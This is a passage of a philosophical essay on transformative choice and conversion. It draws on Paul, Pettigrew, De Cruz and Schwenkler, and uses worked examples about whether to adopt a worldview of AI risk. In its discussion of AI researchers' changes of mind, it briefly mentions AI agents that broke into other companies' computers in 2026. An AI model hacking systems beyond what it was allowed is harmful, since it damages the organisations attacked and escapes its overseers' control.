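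Some people want their preferences to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. He knows that if he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will drift towards hers. He shares less with that future self than with his present one, but he has chosen it as a model, and that seems a good reason to give it more weight.

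Before Ines weighs a future self, she also has to decide whether its values would be new. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them, rather than that his values have changed. Owen's sister might say something similar about her brother's alarm. It is hard for an observer to tell temptation from a change in values, and perhaps no easier for Bill.

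A theory that permits so many weights can still rule out some choices. If Ines would come to value life abroad at only 5, no weight could bring the average up to 6. But when her present and future selves disagree, she can usually find a reasonable-looking weight that favors whichever option she already prefers.

Paul raised two objections to the book in a 2022 review, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. One is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. Ines was worried because she herself would be the woman living abroad, not because she might be unfair to someone else. Pettigrew partly answers this by making the weight given to each self depend on how closely it is related to the present self through shared memories and values. But a sister can share one's values and many of one's memories and still be someone else.

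Paul also doubts that people can compare values meaningfully across such a change. Ines's 2 and her future self's 9 might be on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If her future self uses bigger numbers for everything, that 9 could amount to 5 on the present scale, and emigrating would lose at any weight. The Encyclopedia mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are difficult.

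Pettigrew answers that people don't need to measure the absolute strength of their desires, because they can compare differences. His example is Aneri, who is thinking of joining the police and expects the job to change what she values. Suppose she now values life as an officer at 4 if she eats vanilla ice cream and at 5 if she eats chocolate. She might judge that her change in values would raise the value she gives to life as an officer with chocolate by exactly the difference between those two values. Her future self would then value that life at 6 on her present scale. One more such judgement would be enough to align her present and future scales completely.

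The method shows how the comparison could make sense, but not that Aneri can make it before she has to choose a career. She will be best placed to judge how far her values have moved after the change, when she can remember the old ones.

### Worldviews as things people choose

Economists have built similar models, in which people weigh a present outlook against a future one. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their own experiences. The relative weight a person gives to her current and anticipated worldviews depends on a trait they call mindset flexibility. They take this weight as given and use it to explain behavior, whereas Pettigrew's Ines has to justify hers.

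Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, restates the model and corrects a conjecture about it. A person can hold one pure worldview or a mixture, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. In each period she chooses what to do now and which worldview to have next, but she cannot bind her later selves, who will act on whatever worldview they then hold. She values a future action at

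(1 − λ) × its value under her future worldview + λ × its value under her current worldview,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A high λ means an inflexible mind. Values further in the future also count for less, by a discount that plays no part in the example below.

Liu's simplest case has two worldviews and three actions. For example, Tomas is half devout and half secular, and he can enter a monastery, devote himself to nightclubs, or compromise by going to church at Christmas.

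| Way of life | Value if devout | Value if secular | Value to Tomas now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Nightclubs | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Tomas becomes wholly devout, he will enter the monastery and value it at 1, but he now values it at −1. Conversion is therefore worth (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1), or 1 − 2λ, while the compromise is worth 0. The same calculation applies to becoming wholly secular. If λ is below one half, Tomas adopts one of the pure worldviews in the next period and keeps it. If λ is above one half, he compromises forever, even though conversion would carry no penalty and would last.

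Bernheim and colleagues had conjectured that inflexible people end up with pure worldviews. Liu proved that they need not, and that mixtures can persist with any number of worldviews. So someone who stays halfway between two worldviews isn't necessarily confused, or on her way to one of them. The result depends on a tie, since the compromise has a value of exactly 0 under both of Tomas's worldviews. Liu also proved that if each way of life has its highest value under just one worldview, a person in any equilibrium, or stable pattern of choice, eventually moves towards a pure worldview. But when the values are nearly tied, she may keep the same compromise for so long that an observer would notice no change in her behaviour.

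The model helps show how one number can separate converts from people who never convert. But it assumes, as Paul would dispute, that Tomas knows exactly how much he would enjoy the monastery as a believer and can compare that with what he enjoys now. Liu explicitly calls this comparison a substantive assumption. Adding 3 to every value in the "devout" column would not change Tomas's choices once he was devout, but it would make becoming devout more attractive to him now.

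### Possibilities missing from the list

Each of these calculations begins with a list, such as Ines's two values for life abroad or Tomas's three ways to live. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) are more willing than most critics to grant Paul that the chooser's present knowledge is impoverished. They connect transformative choice with awareness growth, which means coming to consider possibilities that one's earlier credences did not cover. A child who thinks that every pet is a dog or a cat, and then meets a tortoise, discovers a third possibility rather than learning which of her original two is true.

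Conditionalisation cannot describe what happened to her, because it moves credence among possibilities a person already has in mind, and she had no earlier credence in tortoises. Afterwards she can make room for tortoises, perhaps by reducing her credences in dogs and cats in proportion. She could not have done so beforehand, because she didn't know what she was making room for.

An adult who expects to be surprised can at least add "something I haven't thought of" to her list. Suppose Ines gives this a credence of 0.1, the outcomes she has thought of average 7, and staying is worth 6. Emigrating is then worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × v, or 6.3 + 0.1v, where v is the value of the unforeseen outcome. She should go if v is above −3 and stay if it is below, but she has no description of the outcome from which to estimate v. The traveller in Thailand was better off because she at least knew that she would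 get a taste, even though she didn't know what durian tasted like.

Past surprises are some guide to future ones. If Ines has already lived in two foreign countries and the surprises there were minor, she has a reason not to expect −50 this time. But she cannot plan for each surprise in detail. She can foresee loneliness and decide to join a choir if she is lonely. For surprises she cannot foresee, about the best she can do is keep enough money for the flight home.

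Even keeping an exit open may not protect someone who adopts a new worldview. Worldviews come with their own concepts, so someone who has never grasped the idea of divine grace, for example, can't list "I will see my whole life as a gift" among the possible outcomes. Once she sees her life that way, she may no longer want to leave, and the exit protects her only if she still wants to use it.

### Choosing for revelation

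Paul herself thinks people can make transformative choices rationally if they choose for a different reason, which she calls revelation. A woman who cannot know what parenthood would be like can still know whether she wants to find out. If she does, she can rationally choose it, in Paul's words, "in order to discover who you'll become". If she would rather not, she can rationally refuse.

Choosing in order to find out suits some choices very well. A traveller who orders durian out of curiosity is behaving sensibly, because if she hates it she loses only a breakfast. *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* finds an important grain of truth in Paul's solution for cases like this, where the new taste is safe to try and no important objective values are at stake. It finds the extension to parenthood less convincing.

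McQueen, in *Choosing to be changed*, explains where Paul's account goes wrong for larger choices. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. On Paul's account, she could go because she values discovery. McQueen thinks being a doctor who cares about people in need gives her a much better reason. He calls this her practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles she endorses as her own. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match to sit with a bereaved friend without first imagining how each evening would feel. Julia can decide in the same way and still be deciding for herself.

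One difficulty is that going to Syria may change the values Julia is acting on. McQueen asks why this should trouble someone who wants her actions to express what she cares about now. This is a good reply for Julia, but it is less useful to Ruth, who has been told that she cares about the wrong things and wants to know whether that is true. If Ruth consults only her present commitments, she will stay with malaria as her cause, however good her friend's arguments are.

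McQueen also objects that revelation is an unsatisfying reason to give the people a choice affects. If a husband asks his wife why she married him, "to find out what it would be like" is a poor reply, and it would be no better as an answer to a child who asks why she was born. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests in Paul's defence that one could say the same of any choice made from self-interest. This is fair, but it doesn't make the reply any more acceptable to the husband. McQueen notes that Paul allows other reasons to count alongside revelation, and McQueen himself would still accept revelation as a reason in a few cases. It fits a would-be soldier who only wants to know what battle is like. It can also break a tie when a person's values support two options about equally.

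Agnes Callard, another philosopher, points out that valuing revelation gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another. Suppose a woman can either enter a convent or join a ship's crew for life, and doesn't know what either would be like. She would discover who she becomes either way, so a preference for discovery doesn't help her choose.

Pettigrew doubts that Paul's proposal changes the problem. The traveller has the same experience whether or not she eats durian in order to find out what it tastes like, he argues, so choosing for that reason doesn't tell her the experience's overall value. Paul would have her consider only the value of discovery. But if she may set things aside, Pettigrew says, she could just as well ignore only what the experience is like, the one thing she doesn't know, and decide by everything else.

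Bykvist and Stefánsson conclude that revelation does not help the only type of agent who needs it. People who can form some opinion of how good the experience might be can use probabilities, as Ines did. It is hard to see how someone who can form no such opinion could tell whether the discovery was worth making. Most people want to discover things partly because they expect to be glad of what they find; few, for example, are curious about what it is like to lose a hand.

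### Curiosity about a worldview

Even someone who accepts Paul's solution for parenthood should hesitate to apply it to a worldview, because a worldview includes beliefs, and beliefs can be false. Suppose a woman wonders what it would be like to believe that the dead watch over the living. She joins a congregation whose members believe it, and two years later so does she. She has found out what the belief is like, and nobody can correct her about that. But whether the dead watch over the living doesn't depend on how it feels to believe it. Unless she also found evidence in those two years, she is no better placed to judge whether the belief is true than she was before.

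Models of chosen preferences leave this out, since Tomas picks his worldview for the life he will enjoy under it. Liu mentions a related theory by Brunnermeier and Parker that does count the harm of false beliefs, with people weighing the pleasure of optimism against the bad decisions it leads to. Owen could reason like this. Believing that AI was under control would help him sleep better, and if he is right that his own work makes no difference, the belief might not make any of his decisions worse. It would then be worth having whether or not it was true. Most people would think that Owen had overlooked something, and he would probably find it hard to keep the belief while remembering why he had adopted it.

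Curiosity is a good reason to investigate. Ruth could spend three months at her friend's organisation to understand how the people there think, much as an anthropologist lives among people whose religion she doesn't share. Some evidence may be available only to those who take part, just as a person has to try meditation to learn whether it calms her. But the anthropologist expects to keep most of her own beliefs, and Ruth suspects that she herself would not. If the three months changed what she counted as evidence, her curiosity would justify the visit but not the conclusions she brought back. She would still need a reason to think that the change makes people better judges of the question, and the obvious people to ask have already gone through it.

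## What the testimony of converts can show

To find out whether a new experience is worth having, people usually ask someone who has had it. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) uses the example of a mystery box to argue that this often works even when nobody can say what the experience is like. The box is a closet at a funfair. Entry is free, all of its thousands of customers have praised it, and Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, reads about it in a flyer.

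They think Paul confuses knowing what an experience is like with knowing how good or bad it is. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement, but they know they would hate it. Behaviour can also be evidence of how good an experience is. A dog that charges into the sea after a tennis ball is plainly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog. When the reports conflict, Mary can divide her credence between the possible values, as Pettigrew would have the traveller do with durian.

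Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out rational choice in far too many cases. Suppose that Mary escapes and someone asks her on a date. The date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so if she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't calculate whether to accept. Almost any decision could lead to a new experience, yet people make most of their decisions rationally.

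Sarah Moss objected, using the example of the epidural, that the people who report back may differ from the person who asks. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, applies her objection to a man who wants to adopt. He could look up how all parents feel, or only fathers, or gay fathers, or adoptive parents, or parents with family nearby. The figures may differ a great deal, and he may not know which group he most resembles. Pettigrew replies that this difficulty isn't peculiar to transformative experiences, because doctors face it all the time. Even if a treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial, the next patient may belong to some group in which it does worse.

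Pettigrew is right about that, but the problem is probably worse than usual for Ruth. Patients don't generally join a drug trial because they already like the drug, whereas the people Ruth would meet through her friend chose to work on AI safety, and many of them presumably enjoyed arguing about the distant future before they started. Ruth likes work with measurable results, such as providing bed nets, so their satisfaction with the change is weak evidence that it would satisfy her.

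Paul objects, again on grounds of authenticity, that borrowed values are not the chooser's own. Dougherty and colleagues answer that a decision can be "first-personal" because the chooser imagines the experience from the inside, or because she is trying to satisfy her own preferences. They think authenticity requires only the second. Anne expected to be miserable as a mother but had a baby because of the statistics. In their view her choice was not bizarre, because she had learned that she was wrong about what would suit her.

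This is a good answer as long as we can trust the person who reports back to judge what she is reporting. *Who Will I Become?* argues that testimony cannot overcome the difficulty, partly because a transformative change replaces the current self with a different one. That seems exaggerated for a visit to a closet, but the worry is more serious when the change affects the judgement a person uses to assess it.

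### When the change is one of belief

A customer who leaves the closet smiling is close to an authority on whether she enjoyed the experience. Someone who has adopted a new worldview is also an authority on whether he enjoys it, but not on whether he now judges the world more accurately. He will probably say that he sees clearly at last, whether the change improved his judgement or damaged it.

Bayes's rule shows how little Ruth can learn from such a report. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that adopting the AI risk worldview improves people's judgement about AI and that it damages it, so that her odds are 1. She also thinks that 95% of improved converts and 85% of damaged ones would say "now I see clearly". When her friend says it,

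new odds = old odds × 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1 × 1.12.

Her credence that the change is an improvement rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. In the closet case, by contrast, if 95% of the people who enjoyed it would say they did, and only 5% of those who didn't enjoy it would say the same, one favourable report multiplies the odds by 19 and raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.95.

Collecting many weak reports would help Ruth if they were independent. Ten such reports would multiply the odds by about 3 and bring her credence to 0.75. But her friend's colleagues read the same authors and eat lunch together. If something in that life damages judgement, it probably damages theirs in similar ways, and all ten would still say that they see clearly, so the tenth report would add almost nothing to the first.

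Ruth would learn more from a convert who didn't say it. On the same figures, 5% of improved converts and 15% of damaged ones wouldn't say it, so her odds would fall to a third and her credence to 0.25.

The percentages are invented. Some kinds of damage are also easier to notice than others. Someone who has become too anxious to concentrate may well realise it, and if only 40% of damaged converts would claim to see clearly, the claim would multiply the odds by about 2.4. But Ruth fears a change in her standards of evidence, which would be hard to notice because she would use the new standards to look for it. Paul calls this kind of danger "mental corruption" in *The Paradox of Empathy*.

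### Being glad afterwards

Converts often say they are glad they changed, and people considering a change often try to predict whether they will be glad. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why reasoning from such a prediction works in some cases and fails in others. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. Her reasoning was sensible because she cared more about the paper than the film on both days, and her gladness would reflect that.

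A person would be unwise to take a drug that ruins her judgement and leaves her delighted with her terrible choices. Nor should an explorer set out on an expedition if she knows it will give her misleading evidence and wrongly convince her that she has made a great discovery. Both would later be glad of their choice, but neither should count that gladness in favour of making it. Harman sets these cases aside quickly because the later gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. But they are the cases most like Ruth's, since she doesn't know whether she would come back with a discovery or only with the conviction that she had made one.

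Harman is more interested in cases where the gladness is reasonable but still a bad guide. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will love her child and be glad that he exists, but it does not follow that she should have him. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be just as glad of him. Harman thinks the girl should wait, because her life will go much better if she does and because she doesn't yet love the child she would have at fourteen.

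People also become attached to what comes with a worldview. If Ruth moves to AI safety, in five years she may have close friends there, work she is proud of and perhaps a husband she met at a conference. She could reasonably be glad of these even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If she keeps working on malaria, she will probably be glad of what that brings her too. Owen can expect much the same whether or not he goes back to the bank.

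Harman's main argument is about preferences, and she allows that beliefs may be different. Coming to love someone can change what it is reasonable to want, but beliefs always aim at the truth. So there may be a case for adopting now the beliefs one expects to hold later, provided one won't be in a worse position to judge by then, which Ruth cannot assume.

People can still learn from what others tell them about their lives. In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, Harman recommends asking for the reasons. If a mother says her life is better with her son mainly because she can't bear the thought of not having him, a childless friend learns very little from her verdict. The friend learns much more if she can describe what she gained and lost, and what she would otherwise have done. In Harman's version of the mystery box, an outsider can also observe that the people who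 opened it don't seem deluded and seem to be living more fulfilling lives than before.

### Asking a convert for reasons

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, applies a similar test to changes of belief. In the paper's example, Miguel and Catherine are old friends, both philosophers and long-time atheists. Miguel regards Catherine as his epistemic peer, roughly someone as well placed as he is to judge whether God exists. When they meet at a conference after a year apart, Catherine tells him that she now believes in God, but she has to run for her plane before she can explain why.

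If two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, each should become less confident. But if one of them says that 2 + 2 = 5, the other should stay confident and doubt his friend's reasoning. Miguel may not know which of these cases Catherine's conversion resembles, because it may have changed both what she knows and how she thinks. He has no good reason to assume either that she is still his peer or that she isn't.

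Catherine has a similar problem, since she now disagrees with what she believed a year ago. If careful reasoning had changed her mind, she could trust the result. But Lofland and Stark's influential sociological model of conversion gives a large role to personal tension and to friendships with members of the new group. De Cruz also cites a study of young French converts to Islam, several of whom thought that regular prayer and fasting would make them more disciplined. The hope of becoming disciplined may be a good reason to pray, but it isn't evidence that Islam is true.

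De Cruz does not conclude that Catherine should return to atheism. Most people get their original views about religion from their parents and friends, and this has no more to do with the truth than a convert's new friendships do. Brainwashing would be different, because there is independent reason to think that it produces false beliefs. Ordinary social influence counts about equally against the old view and the new one. Ruth's friend may have picked up his fears from his colleagues, and Ruth may have picked up her calm in the same way. Converts do learn from experience that beliefs like theirs can change, and De Cruz thinks this should keep them open to people who disagree.

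Miguel has also learned that Catherine, whose education and background beliefs are much like his, has changed her mind, perhaps because of an argument that he never properly considered. De Cruz recommends that he email her to ask why. De Cruz also thinks he should give a friend's new belief some initial weight before he hears the reasons. It is hard to say how much, and asking for the reasons matters more. Once Catherine has given them, Miguel can assess her argument without settling whether the conversion was good for her judgement.

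De Cruz's historical example is a letter by Augustine, one of the most influential Christian theologians. As a young man he had followed a rival religion, Manichaeism, and had converted his friend Honoratus to it with much difficulty. Augustine later became a Catholic and wanted Honoratus to follow him again. This was awkward because Honoratus had already trusted him once, and Augustine now said that he himself had been wrong.

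In this letter Augustine therefore relied on arguments rather than offering his conversion as evidence. He argued that the alleged discrepancies between the Old and New Testaments, which the Manichees used against Catholics, proved less than he had once believed. He also argued that the Manichees couldn't keep their promise to give reasons for every doctrine. Honoratus could examine both arguments without deciding whether his friend had become wiser. De Cruz thinks that making these arguments could also reassure Augustine that he now had better grounds for his beliefs, even if it couldn't show that his new doctrines were true. But Augustine had argued for both religions in turn, so his ability to make a good case for Catholicism was not itself much evidence for it.

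Augustine also pointed out that nobody can check everything. Children, for example, have to take their mother's word for who their father is. Ruth has to take somebody's word for how developers train AI systems, but she can ask specialists who don't share her friend's worldview whether a particular claim is correct. Suppose that 60% of improved converts and 20% of damaged ones could give her a reason that survived this check. Such a reason would triple her odds that the change was an improvement, raising her credence from 0.5 to 0.75. It would also be evidence about AI, which is what she originally wanted to know about.

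### Accounts of changed minds about AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, became much more worried about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to the program and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he tried to explain why he had changed his mind and why he and equally rational colleagues still disagreed so strongly. He wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research and hadn't paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

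Nobody else can check a visceral reaction, but anyone could try ChatGPT and compare it with what researchers had expected. Bengio also published his reasons separately. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) lists them: many experts agree that superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, though they might take decades; digital machines have advantages over biological ones; and even a small probability of a catastrophe that large deserves attention. Ruth could check the first by surveying experts, although that would only give her more testimony. She could ask an engineer about the second. The third depends on her values as well as on evidence.

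Bengio also wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain his change, since the new belief cast doubt on his life's work, but something else, such as shock, could have distorted his judgment. In Futurism's later report *Fear and Loathing*, a journalist recalls him putting the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Because that range is so wide, no one will be able to show that he was wrong for a long time.

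Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. One of his main reasons for changing his mind was that many copies of a digital model can train on different data and then share what they have learned, which brains can't do. An engineer can confirm this without trusting Hinton's judgement. The conclusion that people will lose control of such systems is a further step, and is harder to check. MIRI quotes two very different estimates he has given of the risk of extinction, but these are a poor substitute for an argument for that conclusion.

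Some people have moved in the other direction. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a former believer who now attributes that belief partly to the habit of describing software as if it were a person. The post recommends replacing "self-driving cars" with "pre-driven cars", and saying that a fitted model classifies images in close agreement with human labels rather than that a network "learned to recognize" objects. Anyone can try these substitutions and see whether the danger seems smaller, but the wording doesn't change what the software does. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company has the same problem whatever the program is called.

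The post also predicts that the "pre-driven" way of thinking will make forecasts more accurate, which people can test. The explanation by bias is weaker evidence. It may correctly explain why the writer used to worry, but a newly worried person could just as easily list three biases that made her dismiss AI risk. As in De Cruz's discussion of conversion, a bad cause for the old belief doesn't show that the new one is true.

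Nathan Young also became less worried, though he was less worried to begin with. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, he says his estimate of the chance of doom fell from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He calls these figures "vibewise", warns that he may be very wrong, and still considers AI a very serious issue. He mainly doubts that pushing for a slowdown in the next two years is the right response. Young separates the risk AI would pose to any civilisation roughly like ours from the risk given where ours stands now, so readers can ask which estimate changed and why. But the numbers are impressions, and readers can't check them any more than they can check Bengio's alarm.

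In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin changes her mind about only part of the question. She admits that she "seriously underrated" the AI industry. She had thought, for example, that industrial robots trained with AI weren't going to happen. Anyone can check whether such robots work without asking whether she has become a better judge. She still thought that the models of the time lacked something about "goal-seeking" that humans and other mammals have, and that an AI would need it before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. The AI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 are relevant to this claim, but they can't settle it until people agree on what counts as goal-seeking. Her account is useful to Ruth partly because it shows that someone can correct a large mistake about AI without adopting a new worldview.

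### Whose stories people hear

Even honest and well-argued accounts can mislead a reader who sees only some of them. Suppose 200 people study AI risk closely, and 40 become much more worried while 40 become much less worried. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second publish accounts, readers will find 20 accounts of growing worry and 4 of lessening worry. They might conclude that studying AI risk tends to make people more worried, although just as many people became less worried.

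Though the figures are made up, the two groups have different reasons to write. Someone who thinks disaster is coming has an obvious reason to warn people, but someone who has stopped thinking so may just want to get on with something else. Young says he wrote his post in about half an hour, while Bengio wrote long essays and gave interviews. A person whose job and friends are in AI safety may also keep quiet about new doubts, but if she does leave and write about it, the break with her old colleagues makes a good story.

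Fame also affects which converts people hear about. Reporters like stories about scientists who fear their own inventions, so Bengio's change of mind is much better known than Constantin's. His expertise makes him worth listening to about what AI systems can do, but it is less helpful on whether governments could control them, and many of his equally expert colleagues weren't persuaded. Reporters can also change a convert's story. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that.

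Ruth's friend will naturally send her Bengio's essays, and Owen's sister will send him the post about the three biases. Ruth and Owen would both learn more from a group not chosen for its conclusions. Ruth could find a reading group that studied AI risk three years ago and ask all twelve members, including those who dropped out after the second meeting, what they think now and what changed their minds.

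## Whether it is rational to avoid arguments that might convert you

The members of a reading group have agreed to read, but Ruth keeps putting off her friend's essays because she is afraid that they, or the company of people who admire them, would change how she judges evidence. Someone who will weigh evidence correctly can expect it to bring her closer to the truth, so Ruth can justify her delay only on the grounds that she might weigh it incorrectly.

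Paul first raised the problem for preferences. If Tomas comes to love the monastery, he will want a life that he doesn't want now, but he need not be mistaken about anything. In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler (2020) applies the problem to beliefs and argues that it is more pressing there, because a person who acquires false beliefs is wrong about the world, however content she is with them.

In Schwenkler's puzzle, someone must decide whether to expose herself to an argument or an experience, and she cares whether the beliefs she ends up with are true. She can't tell beforehand whether it will improve or impair her beliefs, but she knows that if it changes them, she will regard the change as an improvement. Suppose she believes in God and in democracy, and thinks it wrong to eat meat. Judged by her current beliefs, an argument that overturned all three would leave her worse off. She can already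 predict that the "meat-eating, democracy-hating atheist" she would become would disagree.

Schwenkler defines conversion as a considerable change in a belief or other commitment central to a person's worldview. He leaves aside mere changes of credence, so if Ruth's credence that people will lose control of AI rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing else changed, she would not have converted in his sense.

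Schwenkler's examples show that the worry is sometimes reasonable. A secret agent who has to infiltrate an extremist group may find that months of close contact with its members soften her opposition to its ideology. An academic who studies propaganda is exposed to a lot of it, and may come to think that much of it is true. It would be sensible for both to take this risk into account. But a religious fundamentalist may also worry that a sympathetic account of modern science would destroy her child's faith, and with it the child's salvation. Like most of his readers, Schwenkler thinks she is being closed-minded. Yet her reasoning is much like the agent's, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why it is acceptable only in the agent's case.

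### Four policies

Schwenkler considers four policies and finds all of them inadequate. Someone who "stands pat" takes the truth of her belief for granted when she decides what to read, so she always counts losing it as a bad outcome. She may still accept that outcome, perhaps in return for money, company, or true beliefs about many other things. But the more central the belief is to her life, the worse losing it will look, until it seems like a kind of death and nothing could make it worthwhile. Schwenkler allows that this attitude may sometimes be rational, but as a general policy it leaves too little room for learning.

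The opposite policy is to "risk it", which means engaging with every challenge and trusting the truth to emerge. Schwenkler thinks this overrates people's ability to recognise the truth. A stick in a glass of water looks bent, an invalid argument can look valid, and a liar can sound honest. He borrows the term "epistemic temptation" from the philosopher Sarah Paul for situations in which a false or unwarranted belief seems reasonable. Someone who expects to face more temptation than usual has some reason to avoid such situations, and she can see this without assuming that her present beliefs are true.

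One compromise is to proceed with caution, which Schwenkler thinks is probably on the right track but doesn't solve the puzzle. The academic could watch the propaganda while questioning every inclination to agree with it. But she might become less careful, and even if she didn't, she would be testing each new claim against the very beliefs it threatened. Similarly, a fundamentalist who goes to a biology lecture but rejects claims because they conflict with her religion is hardly being open-minded.

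The remaining answer is that it depends on the case. It might depend on how well justified the threatened belief is, but a conspiracy theorist can offer many arguments for his belief, while most people can say very little to justify their belief in human dignity, which they seem entitled to protect. It might instead depend on whether the change would come from learning or from manipulation, but people disagree about which is which. An atheist invited to an emotional religious revival expects something like a hallucination, and a fundamentalist taking a course in evolutionary biology expects ideology. Each would judge the process differently afterwards. If they set aside every disputed belief to judge the process neutrally, they may have too little left to judge it with, as Bas van Fraassen argued about scientific revolutions.

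### The paradox of empathy

Paul gives her own version of the puzzle in *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021). By empathy she means taking up another person's point of view, so as to grasp from the inside how things look to them. The argument goes as follows:

1. Someone who is committed to the truth should be open to new evidence, including evidence against what she now believes.
2. She can assess some of this evidence only by taking up the point of view of a person who accepts it.
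3. Taking up that point of view may permanently change how she assesses evidence, and by her present standards the change would be for the worse.
4. Someone who is committed to the truth should protect her ability to assess evidence.

The same commitment therefore seems to require her both to look and not to look.

Paul illustrates the danger by altering a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, who lure sailors to their deaths with a song that promises knowledge as well as pleasure. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He hears the song and begs them to let him go, but they row on and he recovers. In Paul's version, the effect of the song doesn't wear off. The ropes could still save his life, but they wouldn't protect his judgement, so he would have good reason to plug his own ears too.

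Her main real case is a believer who tries to persuade a religious sceptic. Blanchard and Paul describe both sides in *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*. The sceptic sees no good evidence for God. The believer replies that the sceptic has given up too early, because God would show himself only to people who were open to him. On one theological account, dating back to John Calvin, people have a special faculty for sensing God, and using it is like tasting honey or seeing red for the first time, in that no description can replace the experience. To assess the evidence properly on this view, the sceptic would have to take up religious practice and be willing to submit entirely to God's will.

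Blanchard and Paul argue that the sceptic may reasonably refuse. He fears being changed first and finding the evidence convincing only afterwards, with a mind that his present self would consider damaged. He doesn't fear evidence that he would weigh by his present standards, and he is happy to read some theology. They say that the believer he might turn into is not a "candidate self" for him, meaning that its beliefs and values are too alien for him to regard it as someone he could become. He may still be psychologically capable of becoming that person, which is why he keeps his distance. A believer can refuse the sceptic's outlook for the same kind of reason, especially if he thinks that sin causes unbelief by damaging people's ability to perceive God.

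This explains how two thoughtful people can reach a standoff over religion without either being stupid or lazy. Paul finds it repugnant that a rational person might have to close their mind, but she has no argument showing where the reasoning fails.

Webb and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Unbound Odysseus*, suggest that a developmental view based on psychoanalysis could dissolve the paradox. They point out that Paul also thinks people owe it to themselves to be open to discovery, and that she connects this openness with playfulness and optimism. They describe four positions people can take towards others and towards their own existence, each with its own way of relating to what other people know. This view may well explain why the same invitation excites one person and terrifies another. But a playful and optimistic Ulysses would still lose his judgement if the song was as Paul describes it, so he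 would still need to know beforehand which kind of song it was.

### Whether one has to take part

The second step of the paradox is the easiest to doubt. A historian can explain why people in the seventeenth century believed in witches, and what they accepted as proof, without coming to fear witches herself. To find out whether witches existed, she needs to examine that supposed proof. Imagining the fear vividly might help her understand the trials, but it would give her no evidence about whether the accused had magical powers.

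Empathy seems necessary only where the experience itself is supposed to be the evidence, as it is for Blanchard and Paul's believer. It therefore matters that their sceptic is willing to read theology, because his reason for avoiding prayer and submission does not apply to arguments. The same reasoning would justify Ruth in declining to spend three months at her friend's organisation, but not in refusing to spend an evening reading an essay.

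The boundary is somewhat blurred, because reading can also immerse people. Someone who spends a year reading one group of writers may pick up their sense of what is obvious and what is ridiculous, though no single essay argued for it. But this is a reason to read other things as well, and very little reason to read nothing.

The sceptic can also do some of the assessment before he decides whether to have the experience, by asking how well psychology and neuroscience explain the feeling that God is present. If they show that people would have such feelings whether or not God exists, he should expect the experience to convince him either way. That makes it poor evidence and gives him a good reason to avoid it. If nobody can explain the feelings except as perceptions of God, his refusal begins to look like a way to protect his worldview from a fact it cannot accommodate. The believer may dispute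 the sceptic's standards, but the sceptic can apply them without changing them first.

The third step requires a change that is damaging and permanent, and few changes of belief are clearly permanent. Augustine left the Manichees after working hard to recruit for them. As De Cruz notes, most religious conversions are gradual, so a person usually has many opportunities to turn back. She may not want to take them, though, and the people who never turn back presumably include some of those whose judgement suffered most. Paul can say that a real risk is enough to justify caution, but then the size of the risk matters. If one reader in ten thousand came away from a book with permanently damaged judgement, hardly anyone would consider this a good reason not to read it.

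Blanchard and Paul raise a further problem for people who hear such arguments and convert. Someone from a secular home who hears the arguments for God for the first time and accepts them can at least say that she knows more than she did. But many converts have learned no new facts and instead interpret the facts they already knew differently. Blanchard and Paul think that such a convert can't tell whether she has advanced or regressed, because she has no neutral position from which to compare her two outlooks. She should therefore treat her former self as an epistemic peer, as Miguel once treated Catherine. If people ought to become less confident when they disagree with a peer, she ought to become less confident in her new faith. The same applies to the unbelief of someone who lost his faith in this way.

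This seems too pessimistic about some new ways of seeing old facts. A detective who realises how the clues fit together understands the case better than before, even though she has no new clues, and she can show a colleague why. A convert who can do the same has some reason to trust herself over her former self.

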